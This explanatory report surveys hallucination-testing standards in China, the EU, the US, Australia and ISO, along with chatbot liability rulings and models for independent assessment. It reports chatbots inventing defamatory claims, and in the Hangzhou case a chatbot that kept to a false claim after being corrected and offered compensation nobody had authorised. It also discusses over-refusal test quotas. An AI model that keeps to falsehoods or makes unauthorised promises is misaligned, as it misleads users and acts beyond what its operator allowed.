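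The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), as it is titled in English translation, contains the detailed tests. This national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number means it is recommended, not compulsory, but it has more influence in practice than that suggests because one of its stated purposes is to support the filing and registration of services. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology consider it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given how fast Chinese companies release new models.

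The standard lists 31 types of risk, most of them political, discriminatory, commercial or personal. At least 90 percent of a model's answers must be free of all 31. An appendix offers a reference method:

- The tester builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it at least once a month. Each of the 17 political and discrimination risks needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20.
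- The tester draws at least 1,000 questions at random and has people mark the answers. A second check of at least 1,000 questions uses keywords or software classifiers. Both must reach 90 percent.
- From a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, the tester draws at least 300. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of them.
- From another bank of at least 500 questions that it should answer, the tester again draws at least 300. The model may refuse no more than 5 percent.

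Only a few of the 31 risks concern falsehood. One is "false and harmful information", which requires at least 50 test questions. Another, content grossly inconsistent with scientific knowledge or mainstream opinion, requires at least 20 and applies to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical and financial information. A medical chatbot that failed the minimum 70 questions on these two risks in a 2,000-question bank, but passed all the others, would score 96.5 percent. Reaching the 90 percent pass mark is therefore almost no evidence about hallucination.

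The standard has an accuracy clause that requires technical measures to reduce errors and bring content into line with common scientific knowledge, but the appendix has no accuracy score. The assessor checks whether the provider's documents include accuracy requirements and its technical plans include measures to improve accuracy. A provider could therefore comply by describing a retrieval system in its plans, even if the model failed to use half of the retrieved material.

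The rules on refusal could discourage abstention. The standard requires the model to answer everything except extreme questions and attempts to obtain illegal content, and the questions it should answer include ones about China's history, geography and culture. If assessors count "I don't know" as a refusal, a model that gives that answer to 6 percent of these questions fails, while one that invents dates passes this part of the test. Kalai and colleagues criticised the same incentive in ordinary benchmarks. The standard does not explain how to count such answers, and a separate category for them would remove the problem.

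#### A standard that scores truthfulness

Another Chinese standard measures truthfulness more directly. GB/T 45288.2-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model* (2025), has been in effect since February 2025. One of its tasks is a closed-book test, in which models answer questions on subjects such as medicine, history and science from their internal knowledge. Each ability needs at least 200 test items. The tester runs the test three times and averages the results.

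People can score the answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including truthfulness. An answer with no invented content gets 5, and a pure fabrication gets 1. An answer that gets the main facts right but a detail slightly wrong, such as a year or a figure, gets 4. That scale suits a general assistant but not the benefits agency, since "You must report a pay rise within 15 days" could get 4 even though the deadline is 14 days.

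The standard is voluntary and sets no pass mark. It includes tests with long documents, such as finding details and combining information from several texts, but no test that removes or alters a fact to see whether the model was relying on memory.

Fixed numbers still have advantages. An inspector can repeat a test of 1,000 questions and compare the result with a published threshold, which is harder when the rule requires only an "appropriate" level. A score of 90 percent on 1,000 questions also has a margin of error of only about 2 percentage points. But a provider that assesses itself can write its own question bank and make the questions easy. A hallucination standard modeled on China's approach would work better with a minimum number of questions, a required scoring method and separate thresholds for different uses.

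### Australia's planned standards

Australia has no AI-specific duty to test for hallucination, but its government plans mandatory rules. The government proposed mandatory "guardrails" in September 2024, had moved to a lighter approach by 2025, and changed course again in July 2026. Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points* describes a new Office of AI in the prime minister's department and planned national AI standards that will be "clear, consistent and mandatory". In its *Australian AI Update*, White & Case expects legislation in early 2027.

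The content of the standards is still largely unknown, and Lander & Rogers cautions that it is not yet fully public. In *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), Baker McKenzie expects significant duties for data centres on energy and water use, which are unrelated to whether a chatbot's answers are true. The government's voluntary standard of 2024 asks organisations to test AI systems before deployment and monitor them afterwards. Parliament could make this mandatory, but no such requirement has been published for Australian operators to plan around.

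### Certification under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. Companies often use certification to reassure customers. To conform, an organisation must assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, set objectives, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. Under one of the standard's reference controls, the organisation defines and documents how it verifies and validates its systems, including the criteria it uses. It can leave out a control if it justifies doing so.

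An auditor from a certification body could ask the benefits operator for the test plan, the thresholds and the record of the director's decision. The auditor would check that the operator had a sound process and followed it. The standard does not set a hallucination rate, and the auditor need not ask the chatbot any questions, so a buyer who sees the certificate should still ask for the test results. Certification also does not establish that a system complies with the EU's AI Act, which has its own requirements for each high-risk system.

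### Which rules name a hallucination test?

The table lists the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Who is bound | Evidence, and who can inspect it | Hallucination test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Law, delayed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Declared accuracy and signed test reports; national authorities | Implied |
| EU AI Act, chatbot disclosure | In force | Providers of chatbots | Notice that users are dealing with AI; supervisors | None |
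| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Model developers | Evaluation results; AI Office | Implied |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Developers that sign | Model documentation and risk reports; AI Office | Names hallucination, sets no test |
| NIST generative AI profile | Voluntary | Nobody | Whatever the organisation records; no inspector | Names confabulation and suggests checks |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft | Nobody | Benchmark reports; no inspector | None required |
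| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary framework, details withheld | Nobody formally | Early access to models; federal government | None known |
| China's Interim Measures | In force | Providers of public services | Technical explanations; government departments | Implied |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended, used in filing | Service providers | Question banks and pass rates; authorities and outside assessors | Pass marks for other risks; accuracy checked on paper |
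| China's GB/T 45288.2-2025 | Recommended | Nobody | Scores on 200 or more items per ability; no set inspector | Scores truthfulness, no pass mark |
| Australia's AI standards | Proposed | Not yet known | Not yet known | None known |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | Organisations that seek certification | Test plans and records; certification auditor | Implied |

Only NIST's generative AI profile and China's GB/T 45288.2 directly address false answers and describe ways to test for them, and both are voluntary. The binding laws, the AI Act and the Interim Measures, require accuracy or efforts to improve it, but they don't specify a hallucination test, even though that is the obvious way for a provider to show it. Even the voluntary documents don't describe a test for knowledge reliance. An agency that has promised answers only from its current entries therefore has to write the leave-one-out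 and altered-entry tests into its own contract with the operator.

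## What have courts said about testing and responsibility for false answers?

A person harmed by a chatbot's false answer may be able to sue even where no AI law requires a hallucination test. Courts in Canada, the United States, China and Germany have ruled on such claims. The judges considered warnings, efforts to reduce errors, responses to complaints and proof of harm, but none based a ruling on a measured hallucination rate.

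How testing affects a company's liability depends largely on whether a court applies fault liability or strict liability. Under fault liability, a company pays damages only if it was careless, so a record of careful testing can help its defence. Strict liability applies however careful the company was, so testing helps only by preventing errors.

### Operators and their own chatbots

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied within a week, but the airline would not refund the difference between the regular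 and reduced fares.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small claims body in British Columbia, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. It found that the link to the correct policy did not excuse Air Canada, because customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. The tribunal awarded 812.02 dollars, including interest and fees.

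Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which meant showing that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave false information, and that Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on it. The airline's duty was to take reasonable care that its information was accurate, so test records would have been relevant. Air Canada produced none and did not explain what kind of chatbot it used. It also failed to provide evidence of the correct reduced fare, and the tribunal assumed that this evidence would have hurt its case. A court could draw the same conclusion from missing test records, though this tribunal did not.

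A German appeal court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, has also held a company responsible for what its chatbot said, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). The chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company run by two doctors, allegedly described them, falsely, as specialists in aesthetic medicine or in plastic and aesthetic surgery. A consumer organisation sued under the law on unfair competition. The court held the doctors responsible regardless of what data the chatbot had been trained on or given, and ordered that the chatbot's claims stop. It allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

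The law firm DLA Piper reads the two cases as a sign that courts are in effect holding companies strictly liable for chatbot statements on their websites. That goes slightly beyond the Canadian decision, which at least formally required carelessness. But the firm seems right to warn that operators may be unable to blame the chatbot or its supplier. A California law enacted in 2025 rules out part of that defence. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that it caused the harm autonomously, although they can still dispute causation and whether the harm was foreseeable.

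If the benefits chatbot invents an appeal deadline, the agency should therefore expect to be held responsible for it, and a link to the correct policy entry may not be much of a defence. However, the Canadian tribunal based the airline's duty of care on its commercial relationship with the customer, so a claimant suing a public agency might need a different legal basis.

### Two providers that won

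Providers of general-purpose chatbots have fared better in court. On 29 June 2025, a student in China asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that does not exist. The Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报 (2026) reports that when the student corrected it, the chatbot repeated its claim and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. It acknowledged the mistake only after the student supplied the university's admissions information. It then suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court, and the student sued there for 9,999 yuan.

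The court held that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot act as a company's messenger, agent or representative, so the promise did not bind the provider. The Canadian tribunal had also refused to treat a chatbot as a separate person, but it found the airline liable. The outcomes differed because Moffatt sought compensation for relying on false information about the airline's own policy, while the student wanted the company to honour an offer it had never authorised.

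The remaining issue was the false information about the campus. The court classified the chatbot as a service, not a product. The student therefore had to prove both that the developer was at fault and that the error had caused actual harm, according to Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site. He proved neither. Cai reports in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, an analysis for the privacy and AI governance association IAPP, that the court found no fault because the provider had warned users of the chatbot's limitations and had safeguards against hallucination. Neither side appealed, and the judgment is final, according to the lawyer Ivy Liang.

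A later report in 浙江法治报 (2026) describes these as two separate duties, one to warn users clearly and one to take the industry's usual measures to make answers reliable. Xue Jun, a legal scholar quoted in the report, says it is unrealistic to hold developers responsible for the accuracy of everything their models generate, but that they cannot use this as an excuse to do nothing.

*Can you sue AI for lying?* (Li, 2026) adds that the provider's completed model filing and safety assessment counted in its favour. This is the closest any of these cases came to considering test results, though it may not be very close. China's current standard for such filings checks accuracy only on paper, so a provider could pass even if its chatbot regularly gave false answers, such as describing campuses that don't exist.

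#### Walters v. OpenAI

The American case began when a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights foundation. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link to the complaint. After further requests, it produced a summary in which it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. The lawsuit was also too recent to be in the model's training data. ChatGPT therefore lacked the information it needed, as in a leave-one-out test, and should have abstained.

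Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the claim was false, and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI on three grounds, which the law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes at length:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. He had seen repeated warnings about errors and knew from experience that ChatGPT could make things up.
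- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it met the stricter test for defaming a public figure.
- Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

Of the court's grounds, only negligence bears on testing. Walters argued that it was careless to release a chatbot known to hallucinate. The court replied that accepting this argument would impose strict liability, making OpenAI liable for every error no matter how much care it took. To prove negligence, Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he offered none. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that OpenAI's expert testified to the company's efforts to train and refine ChatGPT to reduce errors, and that the court accepted that OpenAI led the industry in these efforts.

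Nobody challenged the expert, so the court did not need to consider how often ChatGPT was wrong. A company can also lead the industry and still have a high error rate, as o4-mini's SimpleQA results from the same year showed. Goldman points out that a company of OpenAI's size more or less sets the industry standard and so will probably always meet it, while smaller companies may struggle to.

AEI (2025), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends the ruling. It argues that the ruling encourages developers both to warn users and to invest in reducing errors, and that a newspaper that printed such a falsehood would be easier to sue than the developer. A Chinese court has since ruled against someone who published a falsehood generated by AI. The Beijing Internet Court's case summary, *案例丨AI生成不是免责事由！发布者未尽核实义务侵害他人名誉权应担责* (2026), concerns a user whose AI-written video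 script about the death of a livestream host said that the host's team had pushed the host to keep working against medical advice. The AI tool had searched online articles for material, but the user had not checked them. The court ordered an apology and some compensation to the host's agency.

### Two search companies that lost

In September 2024, Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, searched for his name on Baidu, China's largest search engine. Baidu's AI answer falsely said that he had received a three-year prison sentence, and showed a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe. The newspaper Legal Daily, in *【法治舆情】舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026), reports that he sent a lawyer's letter and complained repeatedly by telephone, but the central falsehood never completely disappeared. He sued for its removal, a prominent apology and compensation, including 150,000 yuan for lost work.

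Baidu argued that hallucinations are unforeseeable accidents of an immature technology, and that a neutral technology provider should not be liable for them. The trial and appeal courts both rejected this argument and found Baidu at fault. But they awarded Li no money, because the technology was at an early stage and Baidu had taken steps to repair the damage. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) notes that the appeal court did not impose strict liability.

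If Baidu's "unforeseeable" defence had succeeded, a company that never tested its system would have been safer in court than one that had tested it and found the fault.

In September 2026 China's highest court gave judges general guidance on AI disputes. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that ordinary fault liability is now the default. To decide whether a company was at fault, judges should consider, among other things, the system's risks, what the company did to prevent harm, and how far it could foresee and control those risks. A test of a chatbot's answers would be relevant to each of these factors. A provider that receives proper notice of a harmful falsehood and does not act promptly may be liable. The guidance does not create new law, but it carries considerable authority, and Zhao expects companies' safeguards and technical records to affect the outcome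 of cases.

#### The Munich ruling on Google

The most detailed judgment comes from a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026). In January 2026, Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above some search results, answered a query that combined a publisher's name with the German word for "scam". Google's own autocomplete had suggested the combination. The overview began with "Yes", followed by claims that the company used dubious practices and lured customers into subscriptions. It also linked the company to unrelated businesses. The publisher and a related company asked for an order to stop the statements, not for damages, and German law grants such an order without proof of fault.

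Google relied on earlier rulings that protect search engines because they cannot be expected to check every page they list. The court held that the overview was different because Google's AI had written new statements of its own. In the terms of earlier tests, the overview had poor groundedness, since none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other businesses. The first source listed, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publishers.

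The court also thought that Google could have found this out without contacting the owners of the linked pages, by comparing the overview with those pages, as a groundedness test does. Google had not made this comparison even after the publishers complained on 2 February, and eight days later its search engine was still producing a similar overview.

Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that the overview made sense on its own and carried no warning that it might be unreliable. It added that the feature would lose much of its value if everyone had to check every link. This reasoning is in tension with the Georgia ruling, although Riehl had seen repeated warnings and did check.

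Elsewhere in the judgment, the court observed that Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked the accusations at all. This remark appears in a passage about whether the statements were true. Google had the burden of proof on that question, and an unsuccessful check would not have helped it. The court also left open whether a duty to check begins only after a complaint. The judgment therefore supports comparing answers with their sources, but it does not establish a duty to test before release.

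According to Security Management, Google said that it would appeal and that the overwhelming majority of its overviews were accurate. The accuracy claim may well be true, but high average accuracy would not have helped these publishers.

### Cases still open

Unlike Walters, Wolf River Electric, a solar panel company in Minnesota, claims that it lost business because of a false answer. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* (2026) reports that an AI platform falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices, and that Wolf River says customers ended their contracts after seeing this. If it can prove those losses, the court may have to examine what the platform's owner did to prevent such errors. Other cases have ended too early to show how a court would judge those efforts. The activist Robby Starbuck sued after a chatbot falsely said he was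 at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, but he settled four months after suing.

DLA Piper describes other American suits that don't rest on defamation. Some recent actions treat a chatbot's answers as the unauthorised practice of medicine or law. Other cases, mainly under product liability law, accuse AI companies of harming people's mental health. The product liability cases may bring test records into court, which the defamation cases have not done, because a claim that a product was unsafe raises the question of what the developer's own tests found.

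### Does the threat of a lawsuit make companies test?

Liability should encourage testing, the argument goes, because a company that has to pay for its chatbot's errors will spend money to prevent them, and it can't prevent errors it hasn't found. This holds under strict liability, where fewer errors mean fewer payments. It can also hold under fault liability if courts treat test records as evidence of care. It fails if a company can avoid liability by displaying a warning, because a warning costs far less than a test programme.

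| Ruling | Who won | Was fault required? | Evidence of checks or safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada, 2024 | Customer | Yes | None offered |
| OpenAI, Georgia, 2025 | Developer | Yes | Unchallenged expert testimony about efforts to reduce errors |
| Chatbot provider, Hangzhou | Provider | Yes | Safeguards and, by Li's account, a safety assessment |
| Baidu, Nanjing, 2026 | Lawyer | Yes | Repairs after the complaints |
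| Google, Munich, 2026 | Publishers | No | No check shown |
| Aesthetify, Hamm, 2026 | Consumer organisation | In effect no, according to DLA Piper | None reported |

The two companies that won both had evidence of safeguards, which seems to favour the argument, but they would probably have won without it because the people suing them could not show any harm. Nobody yet knows how a court would treat a careful provider whose chatbot had caused someone to lose a job or a benefit payment.

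The cases do not show that a warning label is always enough. Warnings helped OpenAI because of what one experienced journalist knew, and in Hangzhou they were only part of what the provider had done. Google's appeal to users' general caution failed. A warning will probably help an operator least when it offers answers about its own rules, as the benefits agency does. The agency can hardly promise claimants answers from its current entries and also tell them not to rely on those answers.

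Even where a warning fails to protect an operator from liability, the financial incentive to test can be weak. Suppose the benefits chatbot gives 400 wrong high-stakes answers a year, each costing a claimant 800 euros. If one claimant in 20 sues and wins, the agency pays 16,000 euros. Testing that halved the errors would save claimants 160,000 euros but the agency only 8,000. Marking one round of the operator's tests by hand takes 86 hours, so the agency's saving might pay for a round or two and leave little for fixing the errors. Most people who receive a wrong answer never find out, and few of those who do will go to court over 800 euros.

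Court orders can be more expensive. Google faces up to 250,000 euros for each breach of the Munich order. But such an order covers only particular statements about particular companies, and the easiest way to obey it is to block them. After the Baidu case, the news site NetEase reported in *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (2026) that Li Xiaoliang had received a written apology and that the AI now appeared to be blocking his name. Blocking his name protects him, but not other people about whom the system may invent a conviction.

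Test records also carry a legal risk. The Georgia court held that a developer is not negligent merely because it knows that its chatbot can make mistakes. It would be much more damaging if the records showed that the benefits chatbot confused two deadlines and the developer launched it without fixing the problem. A cautious lawyer might conclude that it is safer not to test, or not to write the results down. But Baidu's defeat suggests that ignorance is a poor defence, at least in China, and Air Canada did not help its case by offering no evidence about its chatbot. A company also has more reason to keep honest records if it expects judges to ask for them.

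So far the cases give operators a reason to reduce errors in answers about their own business, and give developers a reason to document their safeguards and respond quickly to complaints. They do not yet make testing before release a condition of winning. That could change if someone who has suffered a real loss presents evidence, as Walters did not, of what a careful company does. Published guidance, even if voluntary, could help provide such evidence. For example, IMDA's Starter Kit advises operators to set a threshold and test against it before launch, and a claimant's lawyer could ask why the operator had done neither.

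## Who should check the testing?

To decide whether to launch the chatbot, the benefits agency's director uses scores that come mostly from the operator. The operator built the chatbot, ran the tests and wants the launch to go ahead. Even an honest operator may favour questions it knows the chatbot can answer, or mark a doubtful answer generously.

The checker could be an independent team inside the operator's firm, a testing company the firm hires, an outside organisation whose staff work inside the firm, or a public supervisor. The table shows how each arrangement usually works.

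| | Who chooses the tests | Who sees the data | Who can stop a release | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent team inside the firm | The team, within company policy | The team sees nearly everything; outsiders see nothing | Management, or the team if management lets it | The firm |
| Hired assessor | The client and the assessor, by contract | The assessor sees what the contract allows | The client | Usually the client |
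| Embedded assessor | The assessor, within an agreed scope | The assessor sees much of what employees see; the public sees a redacted report | The firm | The firm, or donors if the assessor is a charity |
| Public supervisor | The law and the supervisor | The supervisor sees whatever its powers cover | The supervisor, if the law allows it | Taxpayers, or firms through fees |

### An independent team inside the firm

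Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose. In 2011 two American supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued SR 11-7, guidance on checking such models. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning that objective, informed people should examine a model critically, find its limits and get it changed. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. A checker has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on the launch, and no influence if the project manager can overrule them.

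The supervisors replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge and describes three parts of validation, the checking of a model by people who can judge it objectively. Each part has an equivalent for the benefits chatbot:

- **Conceptual soundness:** Is the design reasonable? A validator might ask why the retriever passes on five entries instead of ten, and what evidence supports that choice.
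- **Outcomes analysis:** Do the model's outputs match what really happened? For the chatbot, this means comparing answers with the answer key.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** Does the model still work as products, customers and conditions change?

Validation generally comes before a model's first use. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before it is validated, the guidance suggests telling the relevant people about the model's limitations, and restricting its use or watching it more closely.

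An inside team can do all this because it can read every log, question the engineers, and repeat the leave-one-out test the same day someone changes the instructions. An outsider has to ask for each of these and usually leaves after a few weeks.

However, the 2026 guidance does not apply to chatbots like this one. A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to choose their own controls. Supervisors expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The accompanying bulletin, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), announced plans for a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. In the meantime, bankers have to sort out many of the concerns themselves, according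 to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

The OCC partly filled the gap in November 2026 with a framework for its examiners that covers generative AI, including in customer service. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent presidential order. The OCC (2026) suggests that controls could be stricter where a failure would have more serious consequences, however simple the technology. A basic program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

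Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the independence of testing may likewise depend on the stakes, and that monitoring may need to cover rare, harmful failures as well as average performance. The framework creates no new requirements, so an American bank can launch a chatbot without an independent test, though an examiner may ask why.

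#### Did validation improve the banks' models?

The most detailed evidence is indirect and comes from Europe. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank (ECB) carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 large banks to examine the models they used to calculate how much capital they needed to absorb losses. A bank has a reason to prefer a model that makes it look safe, because it then needs less capital, much as an AI platform's operator has a reason to prefer easy test questions.

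The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports more than 5,800 findings, about 30 percent of them severe. The ECB let the banks keep using their models, but 74 percent of its 253 formal decisions limited or modified how a bank could use one. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's assets adjusted for risk, and the capital it needs rises with them. The ECB estimated that these limits, together with model changes approved during the review, would raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the investigated models by about 275 billion euros, or 12 percent. Overall, the models had made the banks look safer than the ECB thought they were.

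The banks already had their own validators, but the validators' work was often a problem. Every investigation of models for counterparty credit risk (the risk that a trading partner fails to pay) produced at least one finding about validation or governance, and in 60 percent of them such a finding was severe.

Outside inspection therefore led to corrections in models that the banks' own checks had passed. Nobody compared these banks with banks that had no in-house checking, so the corrections don't show that it was useless. The ECB was also judging its own project, and it acknowledges that some findings arose because national supervisors had interpreted the rules differently.

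A paper published by the Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP, 2022) is harsher, arguing that validation has become a routine in which staff complete the prescribed tests and present results that suit the bank, and that validators are no longer clearly separate from the business. The evidence is the writers' experience with clients, not a survey, but it fits what the ECB found.

A firm can reduce the problem by giving its validators a separate manager and the power to delay a launch. As the 2026 guidance says, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on the organisation chart. But an outsider can quickly check who a validator reports to, while judging the rigour of a review requires reading it. In-house checking works best when validators expect someone else to inspect their work.

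### A hired assessor

Singapore has tried out hired assessors. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how the Global AI Assurance Pilot matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other jurisdictions. The organisers thought too much testing covered only the underlying model, although a finished application can go wrong in more places.

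One participant, Changi Airport Group, was very like the benefits agency. It runs AskMax, a RAG chatbot that answers travellers' questions over several turns of conversation. According to AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025), the testing firm PRISM Eval used automated red teaming to map how the chatbot responded in six areas, and a second firm, Guardrails AI, generated artificial prompts to simulate users. The participants concluded that an application needs tests made for its own setting, with realistic and varied data, and that the outside specialists had to work closely with the airport's governance, IT and business staff.

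In the pilot, Resaro tested Tookitaki's assistant for money-laundering investigators and found that the same model could pass hallucination tests in one system and fail them in another, depending on the subject and how the prompt was structured. A buyer therefore can't rely on a model's good results in other systems.

Resaro also tested Singapore Airlines' search assistant in partnership with the airline and IMDA. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* presents the exercise mainly as a way to develop a structured method that later testers of RAG-based search assistants could follow. The paper argues that outside testers can find risks the builders overlooked and increase users' trust.

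These projects are good evidence that outsiders can test a finished RAG service. They are weaker evidence that hiring an assessor makes services more accurate, because the organisations chose to take part and the accounts come from people who organised or sold the testing.

An assessor who starts work before launch also has no real conversations to study. *Resaro's Bias Audit* explains that when the firm audited an LLM tool that writes testimonials, it had to build its own sample of prompts to represent the expected use. The benefits agency can make this easier by giving the assessor its records of telephone enquiries.

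The chief worry about hired assessors is that the client chooses them, agrees the scope and pays the bill, so a firm that is too strict may lose business to one that isn't. Medical research has had a similar argument about commercial ethics boards, which review studies on human subjects for a fee. Coons quotes Fernandez Lynch, a critic of the commercial model, who worries that pressure from investors may lead these boards to settle for the legal minimum when they could ask how to make a study more ethical. She does not accuse them of breaking the rules. Someone assessing an AI platform under the same pressure could, without falsifying anything, agree to test 200 routine questions and leave out appeals.

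Assessors' concern for their reputation is a weak protection if clients keep bad reports private. Letting the party that relies on the result choose the assessor helps more. If the benefits agency picks the firm and sets the scope, the operator can pay the bill without much influence over the verdict. A promise to publish the report, made before anyone knows the result, would help further.

Assessors could also give more informative verdicts. In May 2026 Resaro and the nonprofit Partnership on AI presented the AI Solutions Quality Index. Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* reports that the method rates each aspect of quality on a five-level scale instead of pass or fail, and supports repeated assessment rather than a single certificate. A buyer can see from a scale whether a product barely passed, but the director must still decide which level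 is good enough for questions about appeal deadlines.

### An embedded assessor

Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their companies in late 2026. Anthropic announced its terms with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

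| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is embedded | Six METR staff | Four organisations |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto a report | The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |

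Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

An embedded assessor can see evidence that a company would not give to the public or to a testing firm on a short contract. In 2026 METR reviewed part of an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR drew on five passages omitted from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and replies to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to indicate where unpublished evidence shaped its conclusions, so readers know which ones they have to take on trust.

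These arrangements do not appear to cover hallucination. METR's website lists the work its recent funding will support, including studies of what AI can do autonomously, monitoring systems, risk assessments and investigations of incidents. All of this work concerns severe risks from advanced models rather than factual errors such as a chatbot misstating a savings limit.

The same access would be very useful to a hallucination assessor, though. The assessor could check whether the agency's old web pages were in the training data, which the benefits operator has to guess, and whether the developer ran five hallucination tests and published only the two that looked best.

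Anthropic compares the METR staff to resident bank examiners, but Anthropic can choose its assessors and ask them to leave, which a bank cannot do. It also apparently keeps the decision to release. METR's earlier post *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* stated that METR had not meant to claim it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. METR also reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but every outsider with an employee's access gives attackers another way in.

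The arrangement has advantages over a confidential consultant's report. A company that can't veto a report risks embarrassment if it ignores one, and it would attract attention by ending the agreement. METR also announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which should make it less dependent on any one company's goodwill. These advantages are weaker for a small operator, since few people would notice if a supplier of chatbots to local councils ended its agreement with an assessor.

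### A public supervisor

Medical device review is the clearest precedent for a supervisor that can stop a release. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices by risk. Most low-risk devices, such as bandages, need no review before sale. Makers of moderate-risk devices usually have to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Makers of high-risk devices, such as heart valves, have to submit evidence, normally including clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective for a stated use. If the evidence is too weak, the FDA can refuse approval, and the company cannot sell the device.

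In device review, the manufacturer still runs the tests and pays for them, but the FDA decides whether the evidence is good enough. The manufacturer pays the FDA a fee that doesn't depend on the decision, and it can't seek US authorization from a more lenient agency. Device review therefore avoids the weakness of hired assessment, which is that companies choose who checks them.

A similar review of the benefits chatbot would begin with its intended use, which is to explain the rules in the 300 entries. The operator would submit its test plan, results and failures, and the supervisor would decide whether the chatbot could launch. The device rules also show the limits of comparing a new product with an older one. The comparison takes little work, but it proves little if the older product was poor, and many existing chatbots have no published error rate to compare with.

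A benefits supervisor could require a fresh review only for a new model and let agency staff edit entries freely, as long as the operator reran the related questions. This would address the usual objection that software changes too fast for outside approval. Staff edit entries whenever policy changes, and if each edit needed approval, the chatbot would give claimants outdated rules during the review. The FDA already has a similar option for medical devices. Since a change in the law in 2022, it has been able to approve a plan for future changes in advance, so the manufacturer does not need a new review for each one.

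Bank supervisors mostly inspect models already in use. This is faster at the start, but repairs can be slow. More than 40 percent of the orders in the ECB's review gave banks 12 to 18 months to fix a problem, by which time a chatbot's developer may have retired the model. The ECB dealt with urgent cases by imposing immediate limits. A supervisor could do the same with the benefits chatbot by ordering its operator to send all questions about appeals to a caseworker until the chatbot is fixed.

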